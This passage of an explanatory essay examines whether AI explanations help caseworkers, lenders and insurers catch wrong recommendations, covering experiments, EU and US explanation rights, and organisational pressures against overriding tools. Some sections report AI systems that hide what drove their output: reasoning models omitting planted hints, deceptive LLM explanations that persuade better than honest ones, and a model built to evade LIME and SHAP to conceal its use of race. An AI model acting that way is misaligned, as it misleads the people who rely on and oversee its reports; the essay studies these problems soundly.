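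Participants accepted correct recommendations 69.9% of the time without a written explanation and 74.6% with one. They overrode wrong recommendations 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% with one. Of these two changes, only the increase in acceptance was statistically significant. Overall accuracy rose by about three points.

Explanations helped participants accept good advice and apparently did little to stop them rejecting bad advice. Mishra and colleagues caution that this is not evidence that participants got better at telling the two apart, because the effect of explanations on agreement did not differ detectably between right and wrong recommendations. The experiment did not find the increase in corrective overrides that the checking account predicts, but it was too small to rule out a moderate change in either direction.

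Participants overrode 30.5% of all recommendations, and more than two-thirds of those overrides were mistaken. They would have done better by accepting every recommendation, because the system alone was right 75% of the time and the most accurate group only 67%. Under these conditions, an explanation that merely makes people more likely to accept recommendations will improve their results, as in the example of the 100 jobseekers.

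The researchers also varied whether participants saw separate assessments of the photographs and the technical details. This had a clearer drawback, because participants who saw them overrode fewer wrong recommendations (35.8%, down from 41.9%), although they accepted more right ones (74.7%, up from 69.8%). The effect came from cars for which the two assessments agreed. Participants seem to have treated agreement as confirmation, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that the system was right equally often whether or not the assessments agreed. Seeing the assessments disagree did not change participants' decisions.

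In many real systems, agreement between sources is probably some evidence that they are correct. But Marta's questionnaire and her register entry could easily both show "fourteen months" because both leave out her job across the border. A screen with a tick for each source would reassure the adviser without adding any evidence.

If persuasion does not depend on good reasons, deliberately misleading explanations should persuade people too. Marusich and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Danry and colleagues in which language models' deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. An adviser at a job centre therefore cannot judge whether an explanation is true by how convincing it feels, even when nobody intends to deceive.

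### Why explanations worked for logic questions

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) report the best recent result for the checking account in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave science and engineering students LSAT logic questions and visual puzzles in which the student works out which shape completes a pattern.

In the first puzzle experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, then saw the system's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their answer at each step. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the system's answer, and was 48.8% after the explanation. Confidence, on a scale from 1 to 5, barely changed when they saw the answer (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 with the explanation. The explanation made students more confident without improving their accuracy, and Marta would find it harder to change the mind of an adviser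 in that state.

A second puzzle experiment compared separate groups of 20 students. The group given written explanations from a language model accepted 84% of the system's right answers but corrected only 16% of its wrong ones. A group that instead saw the system's estimated probability for each possible answer corrected 38%. The groups were so small that this difference could have arisen by chance.

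The results on the logic questions were very different. Another 80 students, again in groups of 20, answered ten questions each with help from a language model that was right on six of them. Students who saw only the model's answer got 48.5% of the questions right, and those who also read its explanation got 72.5%. They accepted more of the right answers (89.2% compared with 62.5%) and corrected more of the wrong ones (47.5% compared with 27.5%). The checking account predicts an increase in both rates. Students with explanations were also the only group to score higher than the model's own 60%.

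The result is encouraging but rests on little data. Each group had 20 students, who each saw wrong answers to the same four questions, so each group had 80 chances to correct one. Students with explanations made 38 corrections, and those without made 22. One or two explanations with obvious flaws could account for much of that 16-correction difference.

The results most plausibly differ between tasks because readers can check the reasoning from the page more easily in some than in others. An LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so if the explanation relies on a premise missing from the passage, the student can look back and see that. A visual puzzle also contains everything needed, but the student has to turn sentences about shapes and rows back into a picture, much like the people who read "left, up, right, up" beside a maze. Reasoning about used cars is harder still to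 check, because the page gives the mileage but not what such a car usually sells for. With predictions about people, even a complete and accurate page may not reveal the error.

Cohen and colleagues also suggest that explanations work better when they take the same form as the problem, but they stress that their experiments cannot isolate the cause. The two tasks used different models, and the explanations may also have differed in quality.

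Bansal and colleagues also used LSAT questions, but found that explanations made people worse at handling wrong answers. Being able to check the reasoning is evidently not enough. The results may differ because of who wrote the arguments. A researcher on Bansal's team wrote logical-sounding arguments for the wrong answers, in the same tone as the explanations of the right answers. The students in Cohen's main group read whatever the language model had produced, and its reasoning for wrong answers may have contained flaws that were easier to see.

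When Cohen and colleagues gave another group of students the explanations from Bansal's study, the students corrected 36% of the wrong answers. This was fewer than with the language model's explanations, but no worse than with the answer alone. If people catch errors by noticing flawed reasoning, explanations could become less useful for checking as language models get better at writing plausible ones.

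*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations from language models increased people's reliance on them, including on wrong answers, but that inconsistencies within an explanation could reduce overreliance when people noticed them. If Marta's paragraph said both that she had worked steadily until last month and that she had been idle for fourteen months, an attentive adviser would stop and ask, but a consistent paragraph with the same wrong figure would not alert the adviser.

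### Links to the evidence

An organisation could show advisers the records behind a recommendation instead of describing them in prose. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance*, clickable sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones, a combination that written explanations often fail to produce. Mishra and colleagues mention that clinicians accepted a system's individual findings from an image more readily than its overall synthesis, apparently because they preferred evidence they could weigh themselves.

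However, people often do not open the sources. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, report that in earlier studies only 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to outside pages. If a source helps people who never read it, its presence may work as another signal of trustworthiness. In one of those studies the researchers had picked reliable sources, so trusting a source unread was safe.

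Warren and colleagues asked 208 people to decide, for each of eight factual claims, whether to use an AI system's verdict or do more research. They made the evidence easier to reach by putting two documents that the system had used on the same screen, where participants could open them with a click. Some participants also saw a written explanation of the verdict, others saw an explanation of why the system was more or less certain, and the rest saw no real explanation.

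The documents were easy to access, and 64% of participants opened both of them for every claim. The explanations did not significantly change how often people used the system's verdict. When the verdict was wrong, people used it 36% of the time without an explanation, 39% with an explanation of the verdict and 32% with an explanation of its uncertainty. Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations need not lead to overreliance when people can also see the evidence.

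But the explanations did change what people read. Without an explanation, 83% of participants opened all the evidence, compared with only 55% to 57% when they had one. The explanations seem to have replaced some of the reading, as one would expect if people are saving effort. This did no measurable harm in the experiment, perhaps because many participants still opened at least one document, but an adviser with a queue of clients might open none.

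The experiment also encouraged people to look closely. The participants' only job was to decide whether to rely on the system, they had up to five minutes for each claim, and the researchers had told them to regard the evidence as reasonably reliable. Choosing "do more research" had no downside for them, whereas delaying a decision does for a caseworker. Even so, some judged the documents by superficial features. Several found evidence more credible when it contained statistics, although nobody had told them where the numbers came from.

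For Marta, a useful link would lead from "fourteen months without work" to the register's month-by-month entries. The adviser would see the gap, could ask what she was doing then, and would hear about the job across the border. This check takes perhaps a minute and can change the recommendation. A link to a general page on how the system measures employment history would be much less useful.

Even a short extra step can make errors harder to find. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a small pilot in which 21 people evaluated a language model's advice on everyday decisions such as buying a lock or planning a trip. Six noticed when the advice broke a requirement in the instructions on the same page, but only one noticed a factual error that could be found by consulting the source. The numbers are too small to compare precisely, but they suggest that people rarely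 catch mistakes that nobody has pointed out.

### When the decisive fact is not in the file

The job offer in Marta's bag is a harder problem than the fourteen months. No record of the offer exists, so no link can lead an adviser to it, and an adviser who checks all three reasons will find them accurate. If explanations help by letting advisers check the system's reasons, a careful adviser would then accept the recommendation.

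The mazes and the logic questions had no equivalent of the offer letter, because the maze on the screen and the LSAT passage contained all the facts needed for the answer. Sound reasoning from those facts was therefore enough to reach it. In casework, a decision can be soundly reasoned and still wrong because the system lacked relevant facts. An explanation that lists only the facts the system used may even discourage the adviser from looking for others, by making the file seem complete.

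Explanations therefore help with some disagreements much more than with others. An adviser can use "fourteen months" to find a wrong entry because Marta can confirm or deny it. The list of reasons doesn't help the adviser find a missing fact. It can also lead the adviser to wrongly override the recommendation if they check a reason against a general belief instead of a fact. This seems to have happened when the counsellors studied by Wan and colleagues saw education among the reasons.

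Advisers may review a system's advice less carefully if it asks them questions first, even though they could mention the offer when answering. In their main experiment, with 180 people, Zheng and colleagues compared a language model that gave advice directly with one that first asked two questions about the person's preferences. People who answered questions felt better understood, but they spent less time reviewing the advice and accepted more of it unchanged, including advice that broke a stated requirement. They were most likely to accept a mistake when it concerned something the model had asked about.

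A job-centre assistant could produce the same effect by asking the adviser whether Marta would retrain and whether she can travel. The adviser reads a recommendation that takes the answers into account and feels that they have gone over the case with the assistant, even though it never asked about a job offer.

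## Whether the reasons a system gives are its real reasons

When the adviser corrected Marta's fourteen months to five, the system still returned "low". Her age and the shortage of local jobs may have been enough to produce that result. Or the reasons listed on the screen may never have described how the system reached it. In many tools, one program calculates the score and another then works out which facts to name as reasons, so an adviser can refute every listed reason without changing the score.

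Researchers call an explanation faithful when it describes what produced the result. An explanation can be unfaithful even if every fact in it is true. Marta is 57, but "over 55" would still be a false reason if the model had given her age no weight. The adviser can check her age against her passport but has no document showing whether it affected the result.

### One score with two main reasons

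Even a faithful explanation can mislead, because there is often more than one. Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with this formula and lends to anyone who gets at least 560:

Score = 600 + 2 × years of credit history − card use in % − 15 × recent applications

Card use is the share of an applicant's credit card limit that they have drawn, and recent applications are requests for credit. An applicant with 3 years of history, 70% card use and 4 recent applications scores 600 + 6 − 70 − 60 = 476, so the bank refuses the loan.

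The applicant asks for the main reason, but the bank can't get one from the formula alone. It can only work out how many points the applicant lost on a factor by comparing them with someone else, so it has to choose a reference person. The table shows two possible choices.

| Factor | Applicant | Points lost against a person with 10 years, 30% and 1 application | Points lost against a person with 5 years, 20% and 2 applications |
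|---|---|---|---|
| Credit history | 3 years | 14 | 4 |
| Card use | 70% | 40 | 50 |
| Recent applications | 4 | 45 | 30 |
| Total | | 99 | 84 |

The reference person with ten years of history scores 575 and the one with five years scores 560, and the losses in each column add up to exactly the applicant's shortfall against that person. But a bank that uses the 575-point person will tell the applicant that the main reason was recent applications, while a bank that uses the 560-point person will say it was card use.

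Suppose a loan officer sees "too many recent applications" and discovers that all four belong to someone else with the same name. The officer has refuted the main reason, but the corrected score is 536 and the bank still refuses the loan. If the applicant had instead cleared the card, the score would have been 546, which is also too low. Neither factor alone explains the refusal, although each is the "main reason" in one of the columns.

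A counterfactual explanation doesn't require the bank to choose a reference person. "With 16% card use and two recent applications, you would have scored 560" is true whoever the bank compares the applicant with. But many other combinations also reach 560, so someone still has to decide which one to show. Some are more useful to the applicant than others, because people can pay down a card but can't take back an application.

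The SHAP lists that Wan and colleagues showed to job counsellors also depend on whom the jobseeker is compared with, usually a sample of past cases. Marta's age might top the list if her job centre compared her with all jobseekers, but it would hardly appear if the centre compared her only with other people over 55. An adviser who objects that age "shouldn't be the main reason" may be objecting to the comparison group rather than to anything in the model.

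### When explanation methods disagree

The credit formula is unusually easy to explain because each factor adds or subtracts points independently of the others. In a model where being 57 counts heavily for a payroll clerk and hardly at all for a nurse, explanation methods differ in how much of that effect they attribute to age and how much to occupation.

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues applied six common explanation methods to the same models. The methods often picked out different factors as most important, and sometimes differed on whether a factor had counted for or against a person. The researchers also asked practitioners how they resolved such conflicts, and many relied on a favourite method or had no principled way to choose.

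Explanation methods can disagree even when none of them is wrong, as in the credit table, where both columns are right. Because of this, an adviser should be wary of treating the first reason listed as the cause of the result. If the job centre had bought a different explanation program, the same "low" might have come with different reasons, and the adviser would have asked Marta different questions.

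Some explanations are false, however. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this for SHAP and a similar method called LIME. Both methods alter a person's record many times and measure how the output changes. The altered records often look unlike those of real people, so the researchers built a model that could detect them. The model used race to decide on real records and a harmless factor to decide on altered ones. As a result, the explanations largely hid the role of race.

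A job centre has little reason to expect such deliberate sabotage from its supplier, but the weakness the researchers exploited also exists in systems built in good faith. The method may test combinations that rarely occur, such as a 57-year-old with two years of work experience, and the model's behaviour in those cases may be a poor guide to how it assessed Marta.

An adviser can test a reason by changing the relevant entry and running the system again. If "low" becomes "medium" when only Marta's age changes, her age mattered to the result. If the result stays the same, the test is less conclusive, because several factors can each be enough to produce it. The loan officer who removed the four applications saw no change in the decision, although those applications had lowered the applicant's score by 60 points. An adviser can see such effects if the screen shows the score as well as the category.

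### Language models that leave out what influenced them

A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers, but that reasoning may not be how it reached the answer. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added something to the prompt that should not have affected the answer, checked whether it did, and then looked for any mention of it in the model's reasoning. In one version, they gave the model example questions in which the correct option was always "A". In another, the person asking said they thought a particular option was right.

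Both versions made the models more likely to choose the favoured option. The remark had the larger effect, lowering accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The models' written reasoning supported the wrong option on its merits. Of the 426 explanations reviewed, only one mentioned what had influenced the model's answer.

Those models are now very old, but Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in newer models trained to reason at length. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, they added hints about the answer to questions and looked at the cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The accounts that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so an adviser shouldn't take length and detail as signs that an account is complete.

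These percentages don't show how often a model's account of an ordinary case would be unfaithful, because the researchers planted the hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues looked for the same problem without planting hints. They asked models to compare two things, then asked the same question with the two swapped. Some models answered "yes" both times and wrote a plausible argument for each answer. GPT-4o mini did this on 13% of the question pairs, while the best models did it on well under 1%. This test detects only reasoning that contradicts itself, so it would miss a model that was consistently influenced by something it never mentioned.

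Other evidence suggests that written reasoning can be quite informative. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, made the hints too complicated for a model to use without working through them in writing. METR reports in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that the models' reasoning then nearly always revealed the hint. A model's account may therefore be a better guide to a long calculation than to a simple influence.

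Unfortunately, the influences that worry people in casework are mostly simple. A foreign-sounding name or one remark in the adviser's notes could tip Marta's result without the model needing to write down any intermediate steps. All these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, and the rates for current ones may be quite different. The method still works for an individual case. The adviser, or more realistically a specialist team, can delete the remark and see whether the recommendation changes. They would have to repeat this several times, since a language model can give different answers to the same question.

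A job centre could also have a language model explain a score from a separate statistical model. Unless the language model received information about how the statistical model produced the score, it would be guessing at the reasons, however well it wrote.

### What the EU Court requires

The person affected has even less chance than the adviser of checking the reasons. The most important European ruling on what that person can ask for is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22. A mobile operator had refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy.

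When CK asked for an explanation, the agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and it sent her a score that indicated very good credit standing. The Vienna court handling her case thought there were clear signs that this information was false, since the actual profiling had led to the refusal. The EU Court did not establish whether the information was false.

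The court ruled that a person in CK's position has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. This comes close to legally requiring explanations to be faithful. If the result the agency communicated differed from the one the operator used, the agency has to explain the difference.

The explanation must also be concise and intelligible, and make clear which of the person's data the company used. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company can't comply merely by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the process in detail, but suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. For the refused loan applicant, the sentence about 16% card use and two applications could do this.

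The ruling does not settle which reference person a bank should use when it lists its reasons. Both columns of the credit table describe the procedure actually applied, and a bank could presumably defend either. A bank would serve the applicant better if it also disclosed the comparison, for example by writing "compared with applicants who just passed".

Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrets limited what it needed to disclose. The Court said that a company making this argument must give the protected information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the interests in the individual case. Austria could not keep a law that, as a general rule, denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. A system's complexity does not excuse a company from explaining it either. A job centre that tells Marta "the supplier won't let us see how it works" has probably not given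 her an adequate answer.

However, the right in this case covers decisions that EU law treats as based solely on automated processing. Marta may not be able to rely on this right if her adviser really makes the decision, although the Court's earlier SCHUFA ruling extended the category to some scores that others base their decisions on.

### Article 86 and the decisions people make with AI

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions in which a person takes part. It gives people affected by such decisions a right to clear and meaningful explanations of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The decision must be based on the output of a high-risk system in the Act's Annex III, which covers areas such as employment and access to essential services. It must also have legal or similarly significant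 effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The article applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.

*The right to explanation in the AI Act* (2025), a manual by the Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center for the Austrian social ministry, confirms that the right covers human decisions as long as the system's output was relevant and did not play a subordinate role. The claim is against the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, not the company that developed it. Marta would therefore write to the job centre. CK's situation is harder because the operator made the decision and the agency ran the system. The manual concludes that a person in her position could probably turn to the agency, since its score is a preliminary decision that prepares the main one.

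When an adviser is involved, telling Marta "The system rated you low because of your age, your work history and the local job market" describes only the system's output. She is also entitled to know what role that output played, so the job centre would have to add whether the adviser could change the category and what the adviser based the decision on.

It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. Formally it already applies, because the Act's amended start dates, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, put it under the general date of 2 August 2026. But the European Union has postponed the main rules on high-risk systems in Annex III to 2 December 2027, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that these include the rules on which systems count as high-risk. Someone refused a loan could argue that Annex III already lists the system, which is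 all that Article 86 requires. The bank could reply that no such system is legally high-risk until December 2027. The article on start dates does not resolve this, but an organisation can avoid a court dispute over it by answering requests now.

### The American rule on credit refusals

American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell them they can request these. "You did not reach the qualifying score" is not specific enough. The official commentary requires the reasons to relate to factors the lender actually considered or scored, and adds that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

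The commentary also deals with the problem in the credit table by allowing more than one method of choosing reasons. A lender can pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants. The choice of method hardly matters with three factors, because the lender can list them all, but with sixty it can determine which four the applicant is told about.

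When a lender combines a score with human judgement, the commentary requires the reasons for a refusal to come from the stage the applicant failed. If an applicant passes the score but a loan officer refuses the loan, the reasons must come from the officer's assessment. If the score falls in a grey zone and the officer refuses the loan after a further review, the letter must include reasons from both the score and the review. It would be wrong for the bank to list the score's top four factors when the officer refused the loan for a different reason.

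Stewart (2026) argues in *Beyond Explanation* that reasons alone don't enable people to challenge a decision. An applicant who reads "insufficient credit history" can't check whether the lender assessed their history correctly or whether a longer one would have changed the outcome. Stewart proposes letting people submit altered data and see what the system returns, without access to its inner workings. The loan applicant could then have discovered that removing all four applications was not enough to change the decision.

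Stewart also collected 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions. In those that had ended, people won 1 of 11 without access to evidence about the system and 56 of 58 with partial access. These numbers are less convincing than the argument for letting people test a system. They are probably weak evidence of what access would do for everyone else, as Stewart acknowledges. People with good evidence are more likely to bring a case. Stewart also coded the cases alone and, in borderline ones, counted access as partial if the plaintiffs could make specific, testable claims about the system, which is itself a sign of a strong case.

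### What to record and what to tell Marta

When an adviser disagrees with the system's reasons, copying the system's list of reasons from the screen into the letter would be misleading in most cases.

If the adviser corrects a fact and the recommendation stays the same, the file should contain the original entry, the correction, the payslips that support it and the result of the second run. It should also keep the first recommendation with its reasons, so that others can later see what the adviser was responding to. The job centre should tell Marta that it corrected her work history and that this didn't change her category. A letter that still mentioned fourteen months would give her a reason that no longer supports the decision.

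The adviser may also agree with "low" for a different reason. Perhaps Marta has mentioned that she cannot use the accounting software that most local employers now expect. The record should then give the software as the adviser's reason and list the system's reasons separately. This counts as simple acceptance in the override rate, so only the note would show that the adviser had made an independent judgement.

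When the adviser overrides the result because of the job offer, the reasons on the screen are no longer the reasons for the decision. Marta could receive a message like this: "The system suggested 'low'. I changed this to 'medium' because you have a written offer for a job that starts in seven weeks. This means you will not get the retraining course. If the offer falls through, tell us and we will review your category."

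The last sentence gives the condition under which the decision would be different. Lumbroso wants every consequential choice to include such a condition, and also recommends that completion reports state what their author did not verify. An adviser might write "I have seen the letter but have not contacted the employer". A supervisor could see from that note where the judgement could be wrong, but not from "Changed after conversation with client".

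Recording the grounds case by case is useful because it lets others assess them. Lumbroso cites a study of sentencing in Virginia, where judges' use of discretion followed racial patterns even when risk scores were identical. The judges did not have to record their reasons in a form that others could assess, and the pattern became visible only in a later statistical study. Written reasons would not necessarily have exposed it sooner, because people can also give unfaithful accounts of their own decisions. The pilots who "remembered" cues that had not been there presumably believed what they said. Advisers can reduce that risk by noting what Marta said and showed them during the conversation, before they write down their conclusions.

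Advisers should also be careful with the word "because". Marta's adviser doesn't know that the system rated her "low" because she is over 55, unless someone has tested the effect of her age. The adviser can truthfully tell her that the system listed her age as a reason.

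## How workload, targets and paperwork discourage disagreement

Marta's adviser may see the payslips, doubt the reasons on the screen, conclude that "low" is wrong and still click "accept". To change the category, the adviser has to type a justification while the next client waits, and may have to defend the change to a manager a month later. Better judgement or a clearer explanation wouldn't help Marta, because the adviser already knows the recommendation is wrong.

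In the best-documented example, Polish job centres used a scoring tool from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups. Staff could change the result but hardly ever did.

### Poland's three profiles

The tool used 24 pieces of information about each person. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, report that eight came from the job centre's records, including age, sex, education, length of unemployment and any missed appointments. A counsellor chose the other sixteen from fixed lists of answers during an interview. Each answer was worth between 0 and 8 points, according to HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018). The software turned the points into two scores, one for distance from the labour market and one for readiness to work, and assigned the person a profile.

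| Profile | Share of unemployed people | Help available | Restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| I (closest to finding work) | 2% | Mainly job placement, but also grants to start a business | Services meant for profile II only in justified cases |
| II | 65% | The widest range, including career advice, training and subsidised jobs | People who refused to cooperate could lose their registration and entitlements |
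| III (furthest from finding work) | 33% | Special programmes and outsourced services, if the job centre had any | None of the regular programmes |

Few job centres ran the special programmes, so most people in profile III got no support. In one office, counsellors met people in profile III as rarely as twice a year, and people in profile II as often as once a week. Marta would lose her extra help if her adviser wrongly overrode the system, but in Poland a counsellor who accepted a wrong "III" closed off nearly everything the job centre offered.

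Jobseekers had no right of appeal against the profile, and the ministry advised counsellors to hide the questionnaire so that people could not tailor their answers. One unemployed person, who had to ask the researchers Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska what the profiles were, told them that the counsellor had just started asking questions. The counsellor's power to change the result was therefore the main protection against a mistake.

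### Why counsellors accepted almost every profile

Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Are the algorithms misleading?"), cite ministry figures showing that counsellors accepted 99.4% of profiles in the first six months of profiling. In that period, more than half of those who did the profiling never changed a result, and in almost a third of job centres nobody did. Overrides probably became more common later but seem to have stayed below 4%.

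Counsellors' agreement with the tool does not seem to fully explain such a low rate. In 2019 the researchers surveyed one member of staff at each of 190 job centres and asked what they did when a result seemed wrong. Of those who answered, 18% said they always corrected it, 40% usually did, 9% did so about half the time, 24% usually left it alone and 9% never corrected it. Delobelle, Scott and colleagues, in *Time to Question if We Should*, describe the system as almost automated because a third of these counsellors usually or always let a profile stand when they thought it was wrong.

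In the survey, nearly three in five counsellors said they usually or always corrected results they doubted, which is hard to reconcile with an override rate below 4%. They may rarely have doubted a result, or may have wanted to look more independent than they were. Some could also correct a result in a way that the software did not count as an override.

*When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found that counsellors were reluctant to override the algorithm even though they were critical of it, and that their reluctance depended partly on policy and on the organisation they worked in. *How Context Matters* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, 2025) adds professionalism and technology to these influences. Earlier research focused on the mental limitations behind overreliance and did not study these influences systematically.

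As AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* points out, the ministry meant the tool to be advisory but also wanted job centres to make more uniform decisions, and these aims conflict because every override makes decisions less uniform. The ministry's handbook told counsellors they could change a profile if they sensed a discrepancy between a person's attitude and their answers. This covers jobseekers who exaggerate, but it is less useful to a counsellor who believes the person and thinks the questionnaire has missed something.

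The software added to the pressure. It required counsellors to type a justification when they changed a profile, and it displayed a warning in green that the system recorded all such changes. The ministry could then inspect them.

The organisational pressure on counsellors came mostly from workload. In 2014 each counsellor had an average of 234 unemployed people. One short-staffed office interviewed 60 to 70 people a day at about seven minutes each, which fills a working day and leaves no time to write justifications. Nationally, interviews averaged 5.2 minutes in December 2014, or about twenty seconds for each of the sixteen questions. In 2015, 69% of interviews took four minutes or less. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska suspect that counsellors did not ask some of the questions.

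AlgorithmWatch reports that staff mostly lacked time to consider decisions in detail, and also feared repercussions from supervisors if someone later questioned a change. Some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

Counsellors' ideas about their own job probably also discouraged them from questioning a placement in profile III. Staff in two offices believed that most people in profile III had registered only to get free health insurance and did not want a job. One counsellor called the profile "a big plus" because it left her more time for the people she could help.

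Financial incentives may also have discouraged counsellors from disagreeing with the system. Job centres that got more people into work received extra funds, which they could pay out as bonuses, so staff tended to offer programmes to the most promising clients. One manager called this "picking raisins". A counsellor could make a struggling client eligible for programmes by moving them from III to II, but the office had a financial reason to give the place to somebody else.

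These causes overlap, so it is hard to say which mattered most. Writing a justification takes time and leaves a record for the ministry to read, so a counsellor who avoids writing one could be busy, afraid or both.

### Changing the answers instead of the result

Counsellors could also influence the profile by choosing different answers. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's 2022 article describes staff who worked around the system without openly correcting it.

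Some of this was unavoidable, because the lists of answers left out some people's circumstances. One question asked what made it difficult for the person to take up work and offered 22 answers, but neither homelessness nor a criminal record was among them. One counsellor said that for a homeless client she ticked "too much competition" if the only problem was having no address, and "lack of job search skills and self-presentation" if the problem was personal hygiene. Others kept asking until they found an obstacle that was on the list, such as poor health. A third approach was to make sure the person ended up in profile III whatever the score.

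Conditional answers caused similar trouble. When asked how they would improve their chances, people might say they would commute three hours a day if the pay were good enough. The form had a box for long commutes but none for the condition, so the counsellor had to decide on the spot whether the answer counted as willingness to commute.

Other counsellors went further and adjusted the profile to what the jobseeker wanted. AlgorithmWatch and HIIG both report this, but the same researcher wrote both accounts. GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019) also reports it, citing the bill that ended the system. None of the three accounts reports how common it was.

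Marta's adviser could do the same. Suppose "medium" would suit her better and the adviser knows that ticking "willing to commute more than 90 minutes" would produce it. The adviser can tick the box and accept the resulting "medium" without having to justify an override, and the case counts as an agreement in the override rate.

This may help Marta on the day, but her file now contains a false answer. The next adviser might send her to a job two hours away and treat her refusal as a lack of cooperation. The people who maintain the system would have no sign that it had misjudged her. A supervisor could not easily tell whether the adviser had corrected an injustice or done someone a favour, because an honest reading of an ambiguous answer looks the same as a convenient one.

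The 99.4% figure therefore overstates how far Polish counsellors agreed with the tool, by an unknown amount. In an official evaluation, 44% of job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted it changed. The state audit office found it ineffective and potentially discriminatory. The government decided to abolish profiling by December 2019 on more formal grounds, after the Constitutional Tribunal ruled in 2018 that parliament should have set out in law what data the tool could use.

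### When only a rejection needs a reason

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to recommend immigration cases for officials to act on. Privacy International, a charity that campaigns against surveillance, obtained training manuals for the tool under freedom of information law. The Guardian's *AI tool could influence Home Office immigration decisions, critics say* (2024) reports that officials accept a recommendation by clicking a button and confirming that the other Home Office systems are up to date, but to reject one they have to write an explanation and tick boxes giving the reasons.

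Privacy International fears that officials will rubber-stamp recommendations because accepting them is so much easier than rejecting them. The Home Office replied that IPIC follows fixed rules and does not learn from data, and that a person remains responsible for each decision. That may well be true, but it doesn't address the difference in paperwork. The manuals are good evidence that rejecting a recommendation takes more work, but they can't show how many wrong recommendations officials have accepted as a result.

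The difference could matter in Marta's job centre, which has the same rule. Suppose her adviser handles twenty files a day, has doubts about six, and needs five minutes to write each justification. Overriding the system on all six takes half an hour, while accepting its decisions takes a few seconds. The adviser will presumably drop the weakest doubts first, which might do little harm. But the effort also discourages the adviser from overriding the system when the doubt is strong and the case is complicated, because complicated reasons take longest to write down.

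When advisers have to justify only their overrides, the records contain no reasons for accepted recommendations that a supervisor could check. Supervisors will therefore find badly argued overrides much more easily than careless acceptances, and advisers may conclude that only overrides get them into trouble.

### Targets tied to the prediction

Managers can also discourage disagreement by judging staff on how closely their cases match the system's forecast. The best-known example involves nH Predict, a tool from the American company naviHealth, which UnitedHealth owns. It predicts how long patients will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital, using records of similar patients. These patients have Medicare Advantage plans, a privately run form of the public insurance for older Americans.

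The health news site STAT reported on the targets in *UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow an algorithm to cut off Medicare patients' rehab care* (2023). According to internal documents and former employees, managers told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the length the algorithm predicted, and tightened the limit to 1% in 2023. Former employees said that staff who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal.

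On a predicted stay of twenty days, 1% is less than five hours. If the target applies to the average over a caseload, staff have a little more freedom, but they can let one patient stay a week longer only if others leave earlier. In both cases, a member of staff who learns that a patient lives alone and can't yet climb the stairs has a personal reason to ignore this. Such a target can also make the tool look more accurate than it is, because if coverage tends to end on the predicted date, actual stays will match the predictions whether or not the patients were ready to go home.

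UnitedHealth denies that it uses nH Predict to decide coverage. It says the tool is a guide to what care a patient may need, and that decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. Staff could still have had targets, since someone else could have made the formal decision after they recommended an end date.

Patients' families sued the company in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023, alleging that it had used the tool in place of doctors' judgement. In their complaint, they say that patients win more than 90% of appeals against denials, but that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Even if the 90% figure is right, it isn't the tool's error rate, because people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

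In February 2025 the judge dismissed five of the seven claims. The claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith could continue because the plan documents said that clinical staff and doctors would make coverage decisions. The judge did not rule on whether the allegations were true. The evidence for the targets comes from STAT's reporting.

### Seconds per case

Polish counsellors had about five minutes for each person, and doctors at the American health insurer Cigna seem to have had much less. ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, described the company's PxDx system in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023). The software checks each claim against a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for the diagnosis. If the claim doesn't match the list, a company doctor signs off the refusal to pay.

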